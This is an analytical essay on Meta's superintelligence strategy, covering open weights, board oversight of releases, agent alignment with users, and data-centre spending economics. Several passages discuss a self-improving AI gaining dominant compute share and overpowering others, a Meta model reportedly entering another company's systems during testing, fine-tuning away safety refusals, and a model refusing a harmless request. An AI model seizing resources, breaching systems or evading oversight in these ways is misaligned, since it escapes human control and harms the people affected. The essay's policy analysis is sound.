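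Zuckerberg accepts that a company should sometimes limit what its users can do, since he asks laboratories to reduce biological risk in their models. He also says that police and armies should always have more resources than the people they guard against, and in some cases better models. He therefore expects much of people's safety to come from a well-equipped state rather than from equality between individuals, though he hopes the overall balance will still favour individuals over governments. He acknowledges this tension, which democracies faced long before AI, but superintelligence would make its consequences much more serious.

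### The hundredfold gain

Zuckerberg himself raises the most serious objection to his argument. Once AI systems can improve themselves, he writes, any laboratory that doesn't devote substantial computing power to self-improvement will fall behind. But a self-improving system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt. It could then overpower everyone else combined with only a small share of the world's chips.

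Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power and the self-improving system has two of them. After the hundredfold gain, those two units do the work of 200, while the other 98 are unchanged. The system then has 200 of 298 effective units, or about 67 per cent. It would need just under 1 per cent of the world's computing power to equal everyone else combined.

Zuckerberg answers that people must direct the significant majority of intelligence. Meta, other laboratories and cloud companies should therefore build enough computing capacity to use what they need for self-improvement to stay competitive and still devote most of it to people's own goals. But his own example shows that people could control most of the computing power without directing most of the intelligence. The table shows the self-improving system's share of the world's effective computing power after its hundredfold gain,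 depending on how much of that gain everyone else obtains.

| System's share of computing power | Others get no gain | Others get a tenfold gain | Others get the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 2% | 67% | 17% | 2% |
| 10% | 92% | 53% | 10% |

The whole industry would satisfy most readings of Zuckerberg's rule if it kept 90 per cent of its computing power for people. But if a self-improving system had the other 10 per cent and it alone became 100 times more efficient, it would have 92 per cent of the total effective computing power. It would still have 53 per cent if everyone else became ten times more efficient, so the rule works only if almost all of the gain spreads to everyone else.

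A more efficient way of running a model might well spread, since it is software that Meta could copy to the chips that serve its users. Rivals would take longer to get it. Zuckerberg writes that companies copy each other's innovations within months and that a two-month lead is incredibly valuable. A self-improving system could use those two months to look for its next gain.

A gain of 100 is also modest compared with an older forecast. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, in Situational Awareness, argued that automated research could multiply effective computing power by 100,000 or more within a year. With that gain, a system with about 0.001% of the world's chips would match all the others combined.

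Effective computing power is not quite the same as power, which helps Zuckerberg's argument somewhat. A system with 67 per cent of the effective computing power would not automatically own any factories, and people could still control its electricity supply. But it might act as a single agent, while the remaining 33 per cent would belong to billions of people with different aims.

He considers two other safeguards. Several laboratories might achieve self-improvement around the same time, so that their systems could check each other, but he doubts that anyone can rely on the benevolence of systems that people don't direct. He also wants laboratories to monitor a self-improving system's objectives closely and coordinate if they find signs of harm. This may be the most important proposal in the passage, but he says very little about how it would work.

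Zuckerberg says a self-improving AI is by definition pursuing its own goals. That seems wrong, because engineers could tell it to make training cheaper, and in his own example it works on something very similar. The difficulty is making sure it sticks to the assigned goal as it gets more capable. Under his theory, people were supposed to be safe without anyone having to align a single dominant system, but in this case someone would still have to align one.

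### Serving the user and not the company

Alignment usually means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend and to avoid serious harm. In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg defines it as making sure an agent shares its user's goals and values rather than the company's. He complains that one leading model refused to help write a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. Many people would share his irritation, because the request was legal and harmless and software companies have no special authority on exams.

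Other requests are harder because the user's own goals conflict. Suppose a man who has asked his agent to help him stop gambling tells it on Saturday night to put $500 on a horse. In the July letter, Zuckerberg promised to help people become who they aspire to be, which suggests that the agent should refuse or at least argue. But then the agent's designers have to decide when a person's long-term aims override a direct instruction, and that decision still depends on their values. The "legal and safety boundaries" that Zuckerberg accepts also reflect the values of whoever at Meta draws them.

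Zuckerberg also thinks the market will solve the problem of aligning agents with individuals. People won't trust an agent with their private affairs if it acts against their interests, so he expects Meta to have solved the problem once billions of people use and scrutinise these agents. Meta's history is a reason to doubt this. Billions of people use its apps, but Veiga (2026) reported in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* that, in the same month as the essay, the company reached an $18 billion settlement with 48 American states over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health. People may keep using something that harms them, or may not notice the harm.

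Muse will soon provide a more everyday test. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them make a sale, Osmonbekov reported, and Zuckerberg expects it eventually to bring in more per person than the several hundred dollars a year that Meta's apps earn from each American user. Suppose Muse could buy the same kettle for $50 from a shop that pays Meta a fee or for $48 from one that doesn't. The user would want the cheaper kettle, but Meta would earn more from the other. The plan doesn't require Muse to choose the $50 kettle, but a user would find it hard to tell if it did. Meta provides a full record of Muse's actions, but that record may not show why Muse never looked at the cheaper shop.

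### Advertising, rivals and control

Zuckerberg does not mention advertising, Meta's main business, in either the letter or the essay. An agent that has data on a person's health, debts and friendships would be very valuable to advertisers, and he doesn't explain how else Meta would pay for the free version.

Meta has a better answer now than it had in August. It says that Muse contains no advertising, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, and doesn't share conversations with Meta's ad systems. In September it also promised to release a version before the end of the year that encrypts a user's data with a key that only the user holds. Subscriptions and sales fees could pay for this. These commitments are significant, but Meta could revise the first two if revenue from those sources fell short, and the sales fees create the conflict over the kettle.

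Critics also object to the choice Zuckerberg offers between personal empowerment and life on a dole. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell assistants that individuals direct towards their own goals, and Muse automates work such as booking and form-filling. Platformer points out that businesses pursue invention and automation together. Meta could answer that the difference is one of emphasis, and that labs that depend on corporate customers will face more pressure to replace workers. That prediction is reasonable, and Zuckerberg does treat automation and empowerment as matters of degree in the essay, though he drew a much starker contrast in the letter.

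Zuckerberg's two futures also leave out decisions that people make together. Tech Policy Press argues that diversity requires encounters with people who resist and disagree with us, which a customised agent does not provide. Beyond listing policies for governments, Zuckerberg writes little about what voters might want. He also warns that delaying American models by even a month could be risky. But in July 2026 Dawn Song, Meta's vice-president of AI research, was among more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies who asked the US government for a framework to slow development, Platformer reported.

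Several writers doubt Zuckerberg's motives. Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, calls the essay "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy", and Bernoff, in *Why I don’t trust Mark Zuckerberg and his “AI future for everyone”*, thinks a company that is behind will want to "empower everyone" to improve its competitive position. Platformer, whose columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, notes that the essay's policies neatly fit Meta's commercial interests. They do, but a self-interested argument can still be correct. More usefully, Downes agrees that AI should be in everybody's hands but doesn't trust Meta to put it there.

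The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who has argued for decentralised AI for decades, also agrees with the aim. According to Shimabukuro (2026), however, he objected that balancing power among a system's users does not balance power over the system. If everyone's agent runs on Meta's computers, a billion people may have equal power relative to each other but still all depend on Meta. Zuckerberg's private mode would stop the company reading their data, and he promises some board oversight. But unless people could run the models themselves, Meta could still change or withdraw every agent on the same day.

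## The promise to open-source the models

If people could run Meta's best models on their own computers, they would not depend on Meta to keep their assistants working. In January 2024, Zuckerberg promised to open-source general intelligence, which would have given them much of that independence, but he left himself room to withhold the best models. By October 2026, Meta was publishing the weights of an older model and keeping its best one closed.

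### How the promise changed

Zuckerberg's January 2024 caption already qualified the promise with the word "responsibly". The same day, he told The Verge that Meta would generally lean towards open source as long as it was safe and responsible, but that he didn't want to be locked into something just because he had said he would.

He described the exception more fully to Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024. He said he had not committed to releasing everything Meta made, and that Meta wouldn't open-source a model if there was a qualitative change in what it could do and Meta felt releasing it would be irresponsible. Patel also asked whether Meta would give away a model that had cost $10 billion, and Zuckerberg said it would as long as this was helping Meta. He did not set a threshold for either the danger or the benefit to Meta.

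His enthusiasm peaked that July, when he published an open letter, *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, alongside the largest Llama 3.1 model. He argued that open models would be better for developers, Meta and safety.

A year later, he wrote in the letter on personal superintelligence that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to publish less.

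On the earnings call that afternoon, Zuckerberg said his thinking had not particularly changed, because Meta had never open-sourced everything. He then gave two reasons for holding models back, which Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes in full. He said some models were becoming too big for most people to use, so sharing them might be "primarily helping competitors". He also said real superintelligence would bring "a whole different set of safety concerns", and safety was the only reason he had mentioned in the letter.

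Zuckerberg was right that the exceptions were old, but his view of the competition had changed. In the 2024 letter, he had dismissed the worry that open-sourcing the models would give away a technical advantage.

In Meta's August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg wrote that "we will resume releasing some open source models soon". By writing "resume", he conceded that Meta had stopped, and open-sourcing "some" models is a much smaller promise than open-sourcing general intelligence. His stated reason was that Meta Superintelligence Labs was now up and running, which is unrelated to how dangerous the models were.

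### What Meta published

| Model | Released | Weights published? | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | Yes, at release | Free for most businesses; companies with over 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Yes, for Scout and Maverick | Much the same, with extra restrictions for developers based in the European Union |
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | No | Available only through Meta's own services |
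| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | Yes, at release | Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | Yes, on 15 October 2026, as Muse Spark Open | Muse Model License: free for many developers, with a separate agreement for large hosting companies |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October 2026 | No | Available through Meta's developer service and coding agent |

After Llama 4, Meta published no weights for a general-purpose Llama or Muse model until Muse Glimmer, sixteen months later. For the first twelve months it had no new flagship to publish or withhold, because its new laboratory was still building one. It then kept Muse Spark closed for four months before Zuckerberg promised, in an Instagram video on 10 August, to open the latest version, Muse Spark 1.2, according to 鲍 in *Meta开源最强AI模型，扎克伯格向OpenAI和Anthropic发起挑战*. So only about four of the sixteen months can be read as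 a sign of growing fear.

Meta kept this promise nine weeks later, when it published the weights under the name Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) connects the release to the original model. The published version is slightly different from the one Meta had been running. According to Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, Meta gave it extra safety training so that it would remain safe without the guardrails of Meta's own services. Lambert thinks the extra training lowered its score by about one point on a widely used index of model performance.

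Muse Spark Open was not Meta's newest model when it came out. Muse Wonder had come out three days earlier. Muse Spark 1.3 had come out on 2 September, and Meta would not say whether it would open that model's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

The licence for Muse Spark Open is also more restrictive than the phrase "open source" suggests. Developers can adapt the model or build it into their own software for free. But a company that sells access to it as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its revenue passes $20 million over 12 months, Riley reports, though Lambert puts the threshold at $20 million a month. Products built on the model must carry a label naming it, and nobody may use it for military purposes or critical infrastructure.

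Lambert objects that such acceptable-use rules disqualify the model as open source in the strict sense. In ordinary open-source software, the author can't forbid particular uses. Muse Glimmer meets that standard much better, but at 30 billion parameters it is far smaller than Muse Spark Open.

The terms also cover the model's outputs. Lambert thinks that if a start-up used Muse Spark Open to produce practice problems for training its own model, it would be legally unclear whether Meta's conditions also applied to that model. This is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's essay, which defended distillation (training one model on another's outputs) on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

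Muse Wonder is closed. Developers can access it on Meta's computers through the Meta Model API or use it in Muse Code, the company's coding agent. Meta offers a second version, Muse Wonder Full, to Muse Code subscribers, and plans to bring Wonder to paying users of the Muse assistant first. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Wang has said Meta generally does not open-source its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. This is a change of policy, since Llama 3 was Meta's most advanced language model when Meta gave it away.

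Kitson contrasts the policy with Zuckerberg's warning that it could be dangerous for laboratories to keep their most powerful models secret. Meta can fairly reply that Wonder isn't secret because customers can use it, though only for as long as Meta lets them.

### The case for openness in 2024

Zuckerberg made three main claims in the July 2024 letter:

- **Publishing a model gives away little.** AI is so competitive that the next best models are always close behind, so a rival who gets Meta's model for free is not much better off.
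- **Meta gains when others build on its models.** Developers who adopt Llama as a standard will write tools for it and find cheaper ways to run it, which Meta can then use. Meta also avoids having to depend on a competitor's closed model, as its apps depend on Apple's phones.
- **Wide access is safer.** If everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can check bad actors, because they have more computing power.

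The claim about standards had a precedent at Meta. The company had published its server and data centre designs through the Open Compute Project, and when other companies adopted them, suppliers made the equipment in larger quantities and the price fell. Zuckerberg said this had saved Meta billions of dollars. He also pointed out that Meta, unlike OpenAI, did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away cost it no revenue.

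The safety claim is strongest where the side with more computing power can use it to watch the other. Suppose a fraudster runs one copy of an open model to write convincing messages to a bank's customers. The bank doesn't need a better model than the fraudster's, because it can run a thousand copies of the same one to examine every suspicious payment.

### If the model is close to superintelligence

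The claim that publishing gives away little depends on what the model can do for a rival. An ordinary model helps the rival make products, but a model that can do AI research also helps it make the next model. Suppose Meta has a model that doubles the speed of its research, while a rival's best model speeds up research by only 20 per cent. In six months Meta would do twelve months of research at the old pace and the rival would do 7.2. If Meta published the weights at the start, the rival would do twelve months' worth too, and Meta would give up a lead of nearly five months, more than twice the two-month lead Zuckerberg considers so valuable.

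But Meta doesn't have this lead to lose with Muse Spark Open. The model trails the best Chinese open models, so Meta's leading competitors could learn little from it that they couldn't already get elsewhere. Zuckerberg's claim could therefore hold even for very capable models if several laboratories reached the same level at about the same time, but it is much weaker for a laboratory that gets there first.

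Meta would also have less interest in setting a standard as AI took over more engineering. Outside developers' improvements to Llama were valuable partly because Meta had a limited number of engineers. If it had thousands of AI systems that could do engineering work well, it would have less use for free help.

This part of the case has already weakened, even without superintelligence. Meta now sells access to its models, so it can lose customers by giving the weights away. In 2024, Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta tends to open-source its infrastructure but not its products, such as the code for Instagram. Llama was closer to infrastructure, but Meta charges for Muse Wonder, which will soon power an assistant that Meta hopes will earn a great deal.

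The safety claim is the weakest. A bank running a thousand copies of a model can stop a fraudster, but more computing power won't protect people from an engineered virus that spreads before anyone can manufacture a vaccine. Publishing the weights makes misuse harder to stop than offering a free assistant would, because Meta can't take them back. Meta could respond to misuse of Wonder by adding a filter or closing customers' accounts. It could publish a safer version of Muse Spark Open, but people misusing the old version would still have it.

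Zuckerberg's plan to adjust after harmful cases emerge could work for a model that a company runs itself, but the adjustments would come too late for weights that thousands of people had already downloaded.

He also argues that open-source software has proved more secure because more people can find the flaws and upgrade to the latest version. With ordinary software, the person who installs a fix is usually the one it protects, as when a hospital updates its own computers. But someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack has no reason to install an update that makes the model refuse, so the comparison doesn't apply to deliberate misuse.

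Safety training offers limited protection for a similar reason. Developers can train Muse Spark Open further, which is one of the main attractions of open weights, and PyTorch supplies tools for doing it. A law firm could use them to make the model better at contracts, but someone else could use them to make it stop refusing dangerous requests. Meta reported strong safeguards in the model, but those results apply only to the version it published.

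None of this shows that Meta was wrong to publish Muse Spark Open. If people can already download a better model from a Chinese laboratory, one more open model adds little danger. That reasoning would not apply if Meta were the first to publish a model with a dangerous new ability.

### The board's role in releases

Zuckerberg wrote in the August essay that having any one person decide how to deploy superintelligence was not in his interest, Meta's or the world's. He said Meta was therefore giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. He encouraged other laboratories to set up something similar and thought an industry-wide version would also be useful.

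For example, the directors might approve a rule that no model may give a beginner serious help in making a pathogen. Meta's staff would test each new model, and the directors would check the results against the rule. But Zuckerberg did not say in the essay whether the directors would check before or after the release, or whether they could stop a model that failed. The timing matters most for open weights. If a director found a problem with Wonder a week after its launch, they could ask Meta to switch it off, but Meta could do little about the same problem in Muse Spark Open because people would already have copies of the weights.

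Muse Spark Open was the first large open model that Meta released after making this promise. The company said it had tested the model under its own Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework and that the model met the thresholds for release. The announcement did not mention the directors, so it left unclear whether they had approved those thresholds or reviewed the results. Meta published detailed results with the weights but had yet to publish the full evaluation report.

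Zuckerberg controls enough votes to replace any director who rejected a release he wanted, which limits how far the directors can restrain him. But replacing them would be embarrassing, and the directors who bargained with him over the new shares showed that they were willing to resist for months. Public criteria would strengthen their position, because outsiders could see when Meta had ignored the criteria.

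Directors who apply safety criteria may be able to keep Meta from publishing a dangerous model, but they have no evident power to make it publish a safe one, so the promise of openness still depends on Zuckerberg.

Some critics doubt that better procedures would be enough. Shortly before the essay appeared, a Meta model entered another company's systems during testing. Chan and Ortutay quote Anthony Aguirre, head of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, asking why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable.

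### Danger, commerce and the date

Zuckerberg's warning in July 2025 about publishing superintelligence adds little independent evidence that he expected it soon. Someone who thought superintelligence was forty years away would have had little reason to give such a warning. But Zuckerberg gave it in the same letter in which he announced that superintelligence was in sight, and the warning follows from that announcement.

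Meta's later decision to keep Muse Spark closed could have been better evidence, because developers who had built on Llama for years might have switched to Chinese models as a result. But Meta also had an ordinary commercial reason to keep the model for itself.

People suspected commercial motives even when Meta was at its most open. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) reports that doubters thought Meta embraced open source because it had come late to AI and wanted to open up the field by giving away a powerful model. On that theory, Meta should have become less open once it caught up. This fits its treatment of Wonder but not of Muse Spark, which it kept closed while it was still behind. A simpler theory, that Meta gives away models when it isn't relying on them for sales, fits both decisions and the Llama years. Meta published its best model when selling access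 was not its business, and has published an older one now that it has something to sell.

The return to open weights counts against the idea that Meta stopped publishing out of fear. If Zuckerberg had believed that models like Muse Spark were close to being dangerous, he would hardly have promised to release an improved version four months later. Kitson reports that Wang even expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and regards that as a good thing. Meta may still see a serious danger somewhat further ahead, and have decided that Muse Spark 1.2 is safe enough to release but Wonder isn't.

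Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research, whom 鲍 quotes, offers a good explanation of why Meta would give away a model that took so much work even if it cared only about money. Most of Meta's American rivals sell closed models, many developers want open ones, and Meta can fill the gap. Large hosting companies will need a commercial agreement with Meta, and developers who start with the free model may later pay for Wonder. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future supports open-source AI but told Chan and Ortutay that if everyone used systems designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if the systems were fully open.

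European law gives Meta a smaller incentive to open-source its models. The European Union's AI Act excuses truly open-source models from some documentation, as Kitson explains, but not if they pose a systemic risk. Constantin notes that the exemption doesn't cover frontier models. The exemption might have encouraged Meta to release Muse Glimmer under a standard licence, but it can't explain much about how Meta handles its largest models.

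Meta's next few releases could help show whether it withholds models out of fear or to protect sales. If it is mainly protecting sales, it should keep publishing each model once it has a better one to sell. Muse Spark 1.2 took about ten weeks to go from closed to open, and at that pace the weights of Muse Wonder would appear around the end of December 2026. That estimate rests on a single case, so a delay of several months would mean little. But if Meta still refused to publish Wonder after it had a much better model to sell and other laboratories had released models as capable as Wonder, lost sales would no longer be a convincing reason.

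Zuckerberg thinks the approach of superintelligence is a reason for both caution and openness, so someone who expected it in 2028 could cite him in favour of publishing either fewer weights or more. Even if Meta's motives were clear, we could not infer a date for superintelligence from them.

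## Spending early: the argument for building before the date is known

Meta's data centres cost far more than its researchers, and Zuckerberg has defended much of the spending on them as preparation for superintelligence. He argues that Meta should build early because nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, and someone who thought an early arrival fairly unlikely could still accept that argument. The spending is therefore weaker evidence of when he expects superintelligence than its size suggests.

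### What Meta has spent and promised

Meta's capital expenditure was about $39.2 billion in 2024 and $72.2 billion in 2025. Its forecast for 2026 then rose three times during the year:

| Forecast made in | Capital expenditure for 2026 | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| January | $115–135 billion | $125 billion |
| April | $125–145 billion | $135 billion |
| July | $130–145 billion | $137.5 billion |
| October | $135–145 billion | $140 billion |

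The January forecast was already Meta's most radical AI spending plan to date, according to *Meta beats on Q4 revenue* (Goldman, 2026). The October midpoint is nearly twice what Meta spent in 2025 and more than three and a half times what it spent in 2024. In October 2025, analysts expected Meta to spend only about $97 billion in 2026, Newsday reported.

Only part of the spending is for superintelligence. Li told investors in Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) that spending in 2026 would grow for MSL, the AI behind the apps and advertising, and non-AI needs. She said MSL's needs were growing the most but did not give its share of the total.

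Meta has announced several very large data centres:

- **Prometheus**, in Ohio, has a planned power of one gigawatt. When Zuckerberg announced it in July 2025, he said it would come online in 2026.
- **Hyperion**, in Louisiana, is due to reach two gigawatts by 2030 and could eventually grow to five.
- **El Paso**, in Texas, has a planned power of one gigawatt and a planned opening in 2028. Meta announced a venture with the investment firm BlackRock to develop it in July 2026, according to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026).

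These dates span at least four years. They reflect how long it takes to get land, power and equipment, and they don't point to any one year for superintelligence.

In November 2025 Meta also pledged to invest more than $600 billion in the United States by 2028. If all of that were capital expenditure and Meta counted from the start of 2025, it would have to spend about $194 billion a year in 2027 and 2028. But the pledge also covers hiring and other American operations, so capital expenditure could be much lower.

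Meta has not given a forecast for 2027. In July Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley mentioned public comments about doubling capacity in 2027, and Li replied that planning was still "highly dynamic". In October Meta again put off giving guidance, saying only that "we expect to continue investing aggressively" (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*).

### Zuckerberg's argument

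On the Access podcast in September 2025, Zuckerberg said it would be very unfortunate if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but he thought building too slowly was the greater risk. If superintelligence turned out to be possible in three years and a company had planned its construction around five, he argued, it would be out of position for what he considered the most important technology in history. He also accepted that AI could be a bubble, as railways and fibre-optic cables had been.

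He set out the full argument on the October call, where he said Meta should "aggressively front-load building capacity". Front-loading means building computing capacity before Meta knows that it will need it. His argument had four premises:

1. People disagree about when superintelligence will arrive. Some expect it in a few years, and others in five years, seven years or longer.
2. If it arrives early, a company that already has the capacity will be ideally placed to benefit.
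3. If it arrives late, Meta can use the extra capacity to improve its apps and advertising, which can profitably use much more computing power than they get.
4. At worst, Meta can build less for a while and grow into what it has.

The first premise describes other people's opinions, and it is obviously true. Zuckerberg did not say which group he belonged to, and he didn't need to, since the argument requires only that an early arrival is likely enough to be worth preparing for.

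The second premise is plausible because data centres take years to build. If superintelligence arrived suddenly, every laboratory would want more chips and electricity at once, and a company that had waited could not catch up by paying more. Meta's plan to give everybody a personal agent increases its need for capacity. Its AI infrastructure of just over five gigawatts comes to about 1.4 watts for each of the 3.64 billion people who use its apps every day, and Meta needs some of that to train models. An agent working day and night for each person could easily need more.

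However, capacity is useful only to a company with models worth running on it. If a rival built superintelligence and kept it closed, Meta could run weaker models in its data centres or rent the capacity to that rival. The second premise therefore assumes that Meta will be at or near the frontier when superintelligence arrives.

### How likely an early arrival has to be

This is the same kind of decision as the one about the flood wall. Suppose Meta is considering whether to build $200 billion more capacity than it would otherwise need, and define three quantities:

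- *p* is the chance that superintelligence arrives early.
- *O* is the net loss from overbuilding if it arrives late, after Meta has recovered what it can.
- *U* is the loss from being unprepared if it arrives early, compared with having built.

If Meta builds, it loses *O* when superintelligence is late, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *O*. If it doesn't build, it loses *U* when superintelligence is early, and its expected loss is *p* × *U*. Building is better when *p* × *U* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *O*, which simplifies to:

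*p* > *O* / (*O* + *U*)

Suppose Meta could recover 60 per cent of the $200 billion, which makes *O* $80 billion, and being unprepared would cost it $1,000 billion. The threshold is then 80 / 1,080, or about 7 per cent. If Meta could recover nothing and being unprepared would cost only $300 billion, the threshold is 200 / 500, or 40 per cent. The table adds the two cases in between. All these inputs are illustrative.

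| Share of the $200 billion recovered | Threshold if being unprepared costs $1,000 billion | Threshold if being unprepared costs $300 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7% | 21% |
| Nothing | 17% | 40% |

Meta's shares were worth about $1,420 billion in total after its July 2026 results, at the price of $560.85 given in *Meta earnings reveal cash flow drops 91%* (Ortutay, 2026). A loss of $1,000 billion would be about 70 per cent of that, though it could include gains that Meta never made as well as the decline of its present business.

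In the 7 per cent case, somebody who thought superintelligence was most likely twenty years away, but saw a 10 per cent chance of an early arrival, should build. Somebody who was almost certain it was three years away should build too, and their data centres would look the same from outside. Meta's spending is therefore good evidence that Zuckerberg takes an early arrival seriously, but it doesn't show which date he thinks is most likely.

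An outsider can't tell which threshold Zuckerberg has passed, because that depends on his own estimates of the losses. His remark about the most important technology in history suggests that he thinks *U* is enormous. If so, even a very small chance of an early arrival would justify building early.

Zuckerberg's third premise weakens the inference further. If Meta could use all the extra capacity profitably in its existing business, *O* would be zero or less, and Meta should build even if superintelligence were impossible. So the more investors believe his assurance that no capacity will go to waste, the less they can infer about his beliefs from the spending.

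### Would advertising use the surplus?

Decent evidence suggests that Meta's apps could use more computing power than they had in late 2025. Zuckerberg said on the October call that Meta was running them "in a compute-starved state". Meta had repeatedly built what it considered an aggressive amount of infrastructure, then found that demand was higher. Nine months later, after much more building, Li said the company was still short of capacity and expected to remain so for the foreseeable future.

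Some of that shortage is Meta's own choice. Zuckerberg said the company was taking a lot of computing power away from the apps to work on future products. If MSL needed less, the apps could presumably make good use of the computing power it freed up.

An advertising model that Meta tested in the third quarter of 2025 used more computing power and data than its predecessors and raised conversions on Instagram by more than 2 per cent. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta reported that several improvements to its models had together raised conversions on Facebook by 15.7 per cent. Li told investors that even tiny improvements bring in meaningful revenue because the advertising business is so big.

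But a company can be short of computing power today and still be unable to use $200 billion of it. Meta's accounts assume that its servers last five and a half years. If the whole surplus were servers, they would lose about $36.4 billion in value each year, or 14 per cent of the roughly $252 billion a year that Meta earns from advertising. To cover the cost of the equipment alone, advertising revenue would have to be 14 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been for more than five years. Recovering 60 per cent of the cost would require about 9 per cent more revenue. Electricity and staff would add to both figures.

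Meta might manage this, since its advertising revenue rose by 27 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026. But some of that growth would have happened without any new chips, because Meta also gained users and showed them more advertisements. The easiest improvements also tend to come first, so although an extra $10 billion of computing power for advertising probably earns a good return, the twentieth $10 billion probably earns much less.

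### Renting out the rest

Meta could also rent its spare capacity to other companies. In October 2025 Zuckerberg said people outside Meta asked for this almost every week, though Meta had not yet agreed. By July 2026 he reported many offers for the capacity "at a significant premium over what we paid for it". If Meta could count on such prices, it would profit even from capacity it did not need.

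Those offers came during a shortage, however, so they are weak evidence of what Meta could charge in a glut. Meta would need to rent out its surplus mainly if demand for AI had disappointed, and other companies would then have surpluses and be looking for tenants too. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, cites an S&P Global estimate that technology companies will spend $790 billion on infrastructure in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027.

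If superintelligence arrived late but ordinary AI kept getting more useful, customers would still want computing power for chatbots and coding agents, and Meta could probably recover most of its money. The loss from overbuilding would be large if AI progress stalled and customers lost interest.

Renting out chips would also set a price that anyone can check, in place of Zuckerberg's assurance that the core business can use more of them. In *A Script for Mark Zuckerberg*, the technology analyst Thompson writes a speech he thinks Zuckerberg should give. Thompson wants Meta to rent out part of its capacity for short periods and take it back only when it can make more money from it. If an hour on a chip rents for $3 and would bring in only $2 of extra advertising, Meta should leave it with the tenant.

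Zuckerberg is open to renting out computing capacity but does not want to rely on it. He told analysts in July that selling all of the capacity for a quick profit would be foolish, because Meta expected much higher margins from selling intelligence than from selling computing power. That strategy is sensible only if Meta has excellent models.

### Chips that lose value

Zuckerberg said in October 2025 that, in the worst case, Meta would have built a couple of years too early. He admitted that this would mean "some loss and depreciation", but said the company would grow into the capacity over time.

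The size of this loss depends largely on how long chips remain useful. A server that sits idle for two years of a five-and-a-half-year life still has about 64 per cent of its life left, which is close to the 60 per cent recovery in the example. If better chips make it obsolete after three years, only a third of its life is left. Buying early also means missing those better chips. If computing power per dollar grew by 30 per cent a year, a company that waited two years would get 69 per cent more for its money.

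Buildings, land and power connections keep their value much better than chips, and they take longest to arrange. Meta has started to treat them differently. Li said in July 2026 that Meta was trying to get as much capacity as possible for 2026 and 2027. For 2028 and beyond, it was securing land and power but leaving decisions about chips and other expensive equipment until later.

Building only the sites early reduces the cost of being wrong. Suppose that $60 billion of the $200 billion goes on land, buildings and power, and the other $140 billion on chips. Suppose also that having the sites ready would avoid half of the $300 billion loss from being unprepared, because Meta would still have to buy chips in a hurry. If Meta could recover nothing from the sites, building only them would make sense once the chance of an early arrival was above 60 / 210, or about 29 per cent, compared with 40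 per cent for building everything.

Li's plan is what one would expect from a company unsure how much computing power it will need in 2028. A company convinced that superintelligence would arrive that year might order chips now because they are scarce. But it might also wait for a better generation, so the delay is only slight evidence that Meta lacks this conviction.

### Cash, debt and Li's warning

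Zuckerberg's last premise, that Meta could slow down, was easier to accept when Meta paid for everything out of its own income. The table shows how its finances have changed since he made the argument.

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | $19.4 billion | $31.1 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Free cash flow | $10.6 billion | $0.784 billion | −$2.1 billion |

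The second-quarter figure was 91 per cent lower than a year earlier, Ortutay reported. Meta's operations brought in $32.79 billion of cash in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026). That was about 9 per cent more than a year before, but capital expenditure grew by 80 per cent over the same period.

Meta's debt nearly tripled in nine months, from $28.8 billion in September 2025 to $83.7 billion in June 2026. Its cash and securities also rose, from $44.4 billion to $90.3 billion. Meta could have repaid all its debt at either date, though the amount left over would have fallen from $15.6 billion to $6.6 billion. So far it has mostly borrowed ahead of its spending. Ventures like the one with BlackRock also bring in outside money, but they usually leave Meta with long-term commitments.

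Meta may go on to raise much more money by borrowing or selling shares. In May 2026 its managers gave the board three scenarios, and advisers later said these indicated a need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, perhaps starting that autumn. EconoTimes, which found this account in a Meta filing, notes that it describes a possible need, not a commitment. A few days later, Almazora (2026) reported in *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow* that Meta planned to sell up to $95 billion of stock, which would be its largest stock sale ever.

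If Meta stopped building, it would save the cost of future data centres but still owe interest on the loans for existing ones. This is a smaller problem for Meta than for a start-up with no profits, and nothing in its accounts suggests that it is close to financial trouble. But each new loan makes it harder to slow down, and in Zuckerberg's own examples of railways and fibre-optic cables, many companies went bankrupt even though their tracks and cables remained useful to others.

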